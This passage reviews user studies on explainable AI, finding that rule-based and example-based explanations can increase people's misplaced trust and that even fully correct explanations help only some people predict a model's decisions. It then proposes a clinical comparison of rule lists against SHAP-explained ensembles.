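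A convincing explanation can do harm. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies found that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on a system's predictions, even wrong ones. Cau and Spano describe an earlier experiment on stock trading in which examples led to more misplaced trust than rules did when the system was confident. Rules therefore share the risk of misplaced trust with examples, and their definite form does not protect against it.

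Even fully correct explanations may not help everyone predict a model's decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested 200 people on an artificial task where they could not use prior knowledge. They had to predict a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that marked the important parts of a curve and were 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent correct. Fewer people learned to predict the decisions well when the explanations were less correct, but even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance.

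This result gives some support to both Rudin and the defenders of post-hoc explanations. Errors in an explanation can prevent people from understanding the model, but people may not understand it even when the explanation has no errors. The explanations in this experiment were not rules, so the size of the effect may differ for a rule list.

None of these experiments compared a NeuRules list or a FLARE model with a boosted-tree ensemble explained by SHAP. A direct test could give two groups of doctors the same patients, one group with the rule list and the other with the ensemble and its explanations. If the ensemble were more accurate, the rule list would be the better choice only if the doctors using it caught enough of its mistakes to make better final decisions than the other group.
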